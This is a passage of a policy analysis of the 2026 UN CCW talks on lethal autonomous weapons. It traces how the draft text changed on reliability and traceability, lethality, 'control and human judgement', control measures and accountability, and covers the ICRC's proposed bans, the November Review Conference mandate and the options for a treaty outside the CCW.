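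The requirement for predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable functioning was missing from the December text but returned in the July draft. In August the ICRC called it essential. The revised draft of 3 September dropped explainability and kept the other three. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final report contains none of the four.

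According to the United Nations transcript for that afternoon, a delegate from Nottingham University had offered definitions. *Reliability* is the probability that the weapon functions correctly. *Predictability* means being able to anticipate its behaviour in foreseeable conditions, such as dry farmland. *Traceability* means recording and keeping enough information to reconstruct what it did, and *explainability* means understanding why it did it. Explainability is hard to achieve with an image classifier, and there is a case for not making it an absolute requirement. Traceability is much easier because it mostly means keeping records, and investigators would need it most.

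The final report still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects, as In den Bosch told a preparatory meeting in September.

### Does the weapon have to kill?

The December text covered a weapon even if its use only injured people or damaged objects. The final report covers a system that can engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". Before the Group adopted this wording, the Chair recorded that a system that can kill is covered whenever an army uses it, whatever its designers built it for.

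The valley munitions therefore count even when they hit only an empty truck. A device that catches drones in a net probably does not count, and neither would a weapon that could injure people but not kill them. The Nottingham delegate objected that this ranks deaths above injuries and damage, although the duty of distinction protects civilians from all three.

The change probably matters little for missiles and armed drones, because almost any weapon that can destroy a truck can kill its driver. It matters more for weapons that stun or disable people. A manufacturer might also argue that its anti-drone gun is not meant to kill anyone. The Chair's explanation answers that argument, but it is only a statement on the record, which a government could contest later.

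The Chair also explained an exception for a "specific group of targets", much as the Pentagon does. According to the United Nations transcript, the phrase means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. If they choose only a category, such as any rocket launcher in the valley, and the system decides which objects in it to attack, the weapon is covered.

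In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari raises a different problem, that the final report's wording may cover too much. The June text covered "functionally integrated" parts, which would have left out a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The final report covers weapons and technological components "operating together". In a network, one sensor may detect a target, a second system may confirm it and a third may fire, and these roles can change from one attack to the next. Sari warns that software and sensors that are not weapons could become parts of a weapon simply because they can contribute to it, and might then need a legal review.

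The Chair thought the old and new phrases meant the same thing. If Sari is right, the definition became narrower in one respect and wider in another, and might in some circumstances cover software like Maven that the Pentagon's directive leaves out.

### Who exercises the control?

In the final week, the Chair changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". The word "human" now applies only to "judgement", where before it applied to both nouns. Read by itself, the new phrase allows for control by something other than a person.

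Israel had asked for the change, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The Israeli delegate argued that the old phrase suggests someone must control the weapon continuously while it operates, when in practice people might exercise their judgement through the weapon's design, the mission plan and the decision to activate it. The British delegate added that human mechanisms are "only one facet" of the controls an army may need to comply with the law.

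Pakistan's delegate replied that every control measure is a human one. People fix the area, limit the time, set the target profile and keep the ability to switch the weapon off. Writing "control" without "human" lets readers think that a machine could control itself. Finland's delegate soon came close to that reading, saying that a weapon's "onboard intelligence and self-control" could abort an attack. A munition that breaks off an attack when it detects refugees is clearly better than one that does not, but no person is controlling it at that moment.

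Sri Lanka and Panama also thought the phrase affected who could be punished. Sri Lanka's delegate said that war crimes depend on human intent and knowledge. If control becomes purely technical, it is harder to hold a commander responsible for the software's failure. Panama's delegate said that human control is needed to determine who would be legally responsible for a violation. China also preferred the old order, so the dispute did not simply divide military powers from everyone else.

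The new order did less damage than its critics feared, because the Chair's proposal also said that human beings exercise the control, "directly or indirectly". The more important argument was about a condition in the same sentence, which let people exercise control indirectly "provided they determine", from an attack's anticipated effects, that the attack will comply with the law.

Suppose the commander studies the valley at noon, concludes in good faith that the munitions will comply, and launches them at two, but refugees appear at three. Pakistan's delegate feared that the noon decision would satisfy such a clause even if no one could do anything about the munitions afterwards. He distinguished care, "a standard of conduct", from capacity, "an ability to act". Israel had the opposite concern and wanted to remove the condition because it might seem to require a human determination for every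 use.

Ireland proposed that people must remain able to act on their judgement throughout the operation. Singapore's delegate answered that this is impossible in air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds. The Finnish delegate noted that every weapon passes a point after which nobody can call it back. As a compromise, Norway proposed that people would need to be able to act only when the law requires a judgement, including a new one because circumstances have changed.

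Norway's version seems the best of these. Refugees on the road would oblige a commander to reconsider, so somebody would need to be able to recall the munitions. A rocket a few seconds from the base does not require a new decision, so the automatic gun could keep firing. But governments remained far apart, as Türkiye's closing statement shows. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that "control and human judgement" creates no standard beyond existing IHL.

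### Requirements or suggestions

The December text listed ways to keep control, including being able to deactivate the weapon, fixing the mission parameters, and limiting target types, duration, area and the number of engagements. Governments disagreed about whether an army has to use all of them.

The ICRC's delegate argued that the measures should be obligatory, because they are already general, with no maximum area or time, and armies already take them with existing weapons. Bangladesh, Belgium and Pakistan also wanted obligations. Israel asked for the wording "can include, where appropriate", which would make the list a set of examples. Australia and Canada said the right measures depend on the circumstances. Norway's delegate praised the Chair's opening line as "quite clever" because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. That wording may have been the only way to get agreement,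 but a commander who ignores the list and an investigator who relies on it could both cite the text in their support.

The revised draft of 3 September then added "as feasible" to the paragraph on what people must consider when they exercise control. Sri Lanka's delegate warned that this could turn a legal duty into an "operational preference", since a busy army can always call monitoring unfeasible. The American delegate had defended the concept earlier in the week, arguing that feasibility is already part of the duty to take precautions and that an army sometimes cannot recall or neutralise a weapon. He accepted that an army always needs a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the anticipated effects, and measures to limit civilian harm.

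The United States tried to strengthen the list in some places as well as weaken it in others. Its delegate thought the statement that people "can" limit a weapon's effects was too weak, because the law requires them to do so when necessary. He also proposed a clause on redirecting, suspending or cancelling an engagement where feasible. For the valley munitions, that clause might have been more useful than another general reference to control.

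The Chair dropped the limit on the number of engagements from the proposals that week. Denmark welcomed the deletion, and some delegations thought the limit redundant because the text already referred to the scale of an operation. Egypt, Ireland, Nigeria, Norway, Portugal and the ICRC wanted the limit back. Norway's delegate called it a very practical way to keep results in line with the commander's intentions, since the weapon would need authorisation again after a set number of attacks. China wanted to keep only the limit on types of target, because it found limits on scale, time and area too restrictive.

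Norway has the better argument, because "scale" could mean one munition over a large valley or forty over a small one, and the crew would not know from either meaning when to stop and look at what they have hit.

Belgium raised a smaller point about the draft, which let "a human" authorise changes to the mission. The delegate pointed out that this human could be an employee of the manufacturer, approving whatever the weapon proposed, and asked for the words "a human operating the system".

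### The accountability clauses

The December text had five clauses on responsibility:

- States, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible, because responsibility cannot pass to machines.
- States must ensure individual accountability, including through a responsible chain of human command.
- States should provide understandable interfaces, instructions and training.
- States must prevent and suppress violations by people under their jurisdiction.
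- States must have effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may involve violations, and to act on them.

In March, Stop Killer Robots (2026) welcomed the first of these, but told delegates that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. The campaign had a point, since the officer responsible under a chain of command may have had no real chance to prevent the strike.

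The section survived better than most of the text, and the Chair listed responsibility and accountability among the final report's contents. But on 3 September he explained that he had amended two clauses to reflect states' differing obligations. One of them, which from its position appears to be the clause on investigations, now held only the essentials, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters".

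Even the December wording would have left the investigation to the army that made the mistake, with no duty to publish the result or show outsiders the records. That wording would have made little difference after the strike on the school in Minab, which the Pentagon investigated without releasing its report. A requirement for traceability might at least have ensured that investigators had records to examine. Governments have agreed that people must answer for what these weapons do, but they have not agreed to keep the evidence needed to identify who was responsible.

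Human Rights Watch reports that the references to ethics and to the weapons' design and development were also removed. The December text had required states to take its prohibitions and measures into account from the design stage. Without that requirement, more of the responsibility falls on the people who use a weapon.

### Why they disagree

The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records the position Russia explained at the September meeting. Russia sees no convincing case for new prohibitions, because international humanitarian law already applies in full, and it expects autonomous weapons to reduce the harm war causes. The United States also opposes a treaty and prefers voluntary norms.

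Russia and the United States do not always agree. Russia wanted the report to affirm that IHL applies "regardless of the technology used". The American delegate objected that some rules, such as those on mines and incendiary weapons, apply only to a particular technology.

Türkiye was the most explicit about what it had not accepted. It stated for the record that the elements create no obligations, that every "must" reflects only duties a state already has, and that the Group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty. It also did not want the report to require anyone to share source code or training data. That concern is real for a country that exports drones, but it does not justify keeping no records.

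India called the revised draft "very promising" but wanted measures that armies could put into practice, and verbs that did not prejudge whether the eventual instrument would be binding. It also wanted the text to address the risk of weapons being diverted to others, a request Armenia supported.

Austria's delegate complained in September that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Austria accepted the result because it was a basis for negotiating a treaty, and argued that another round of discussion would solve nothing. Norway's delegate called the revised draft a "razor-thin landing zone" that would fail if anyone weakened it further. Panama wanted to act while it was still possible to prevent machines from crossing a "dangerous moral red line".

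So the consensus depended partly on incompatible expectations. Austria and Norway joined because they saw the elements as a first step towards a treaty, while Türkiye joined on the understanding that they were not a step towards one.

### What the ICRC would add

The ICRC accepted the July draft as a basis for negotiations but thought the draft did too little beyond restating existing law. In August, the ICRC proposed two additions.

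The first is a ban on developing or using autonomous weapons that people trigger by their "presence, proximity or contact", or whose target profile represents people. The wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning those mines. The ban would cover how an army uses a weapon as well as how it is designed, so a commander could not take munitions built to attack launchers and give them a target profile for men with rifles. It would not forbid an attack on a tank merely because there are people inside.

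The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would pose no significant risk of violations. They might attack civilians, the wounded or people trying to surrender. The ICRC also warns that armed groups and terrorists could acquire the weapons, and that police forces could adopt them even though human rights law allows force only when it is absolutely necessary.

The second addition would restore a limit from earlier versions of the rolling text, which allowed autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks and warships. The valley munitions could still attack purpose-built rocket launchers, but not the warehouse where the crews reload, which is a military objective only because of its current use. The army could still bomb the warehouse if a person chose the target.

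These limits would apply alongside those on area, time and number of engagements. An army would have to forgo some lawful targets, and governments that think IHL is sufficient have little reason to accept the limits. Their practical advantage is that an investigator could establish from the target profile whether a weapon was set to attack people, without having to settle what "control" means or judge how much of it the operator had.

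### The November conference

The CCW's parties held their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. By August, according to Stop Killer Robots, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text. During the conference, the campaign counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. That count includes states that were only open to negotiating, so it does not show that 98 governments would accept any particular rule.

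Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Jurist reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented the conference from authorising treaty negotiations. The parties instead gave the GGE two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument. They will not decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework until after the drafting.

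The Swiss government, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that the conference had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Stop Killer Robots called the mandate diluted and said it would delay a ban on weapons that target people.

The new mandate goes further than the last one because the Group must now draft an instrument, not just formulate its elements. That should force governments to choose between words like "must", "should" and "can". But they postponed deciding whether the instrument will be binding, and that decision affects every other clause. A government that expects a voluntary framework may accept strong wording because it would carry no legal obligation, then refuse to make the same wording binding in 2028. One that fears a binding protocol will try to weaken each clause in the meantime.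 The consensus rule remains, so either kind of government can block the text at the end.

### Outside the CCW

The UN General Assembly can pass a resolution by majority vote. In December 2024 it adopted one on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, and arranged consultations in New York open to all UN members. In November 2025, 156 states voted in the Assembly's disarmament committee for a text that urged the CCW to complete its elements with a view to future negotiations. Five states voted against it, including Russia and the United States. The United States had supported the 2024 resolution. These votes are not legally binding, but they show that most governments want rules and that the consensus in Geneva understates this support.

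The Assembly could also vote to begin treaty negotiations itself, as it did in 2016 for the treaty that bans nuclear weapons. Or a group of states could negotiate on their own. Groups of states banned anti-personnel mines this way in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after talks in the CCW had failed to produce a ban.

Russia says that discussing autonomous weapons outside the CCW would be counterproductive. It would also lose its power to block the text if negotiations moved to another forum. A treaty negotiated outside the CCW could include the ban the ICRC has proposed and a proper requirement to keep records, because its supporters would not need Russian or American consent.

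A treaty on autonomous weapons would bind only the states that joined it. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have stayed out of the treaties on mines and cluster munitions, and would probably stay out of this one. States that join can also leave. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland moved to withdraw from the mine treaty because they feared a Russian attack, and a government with similar fears might be just as reluctant to give up autonomous weapons.
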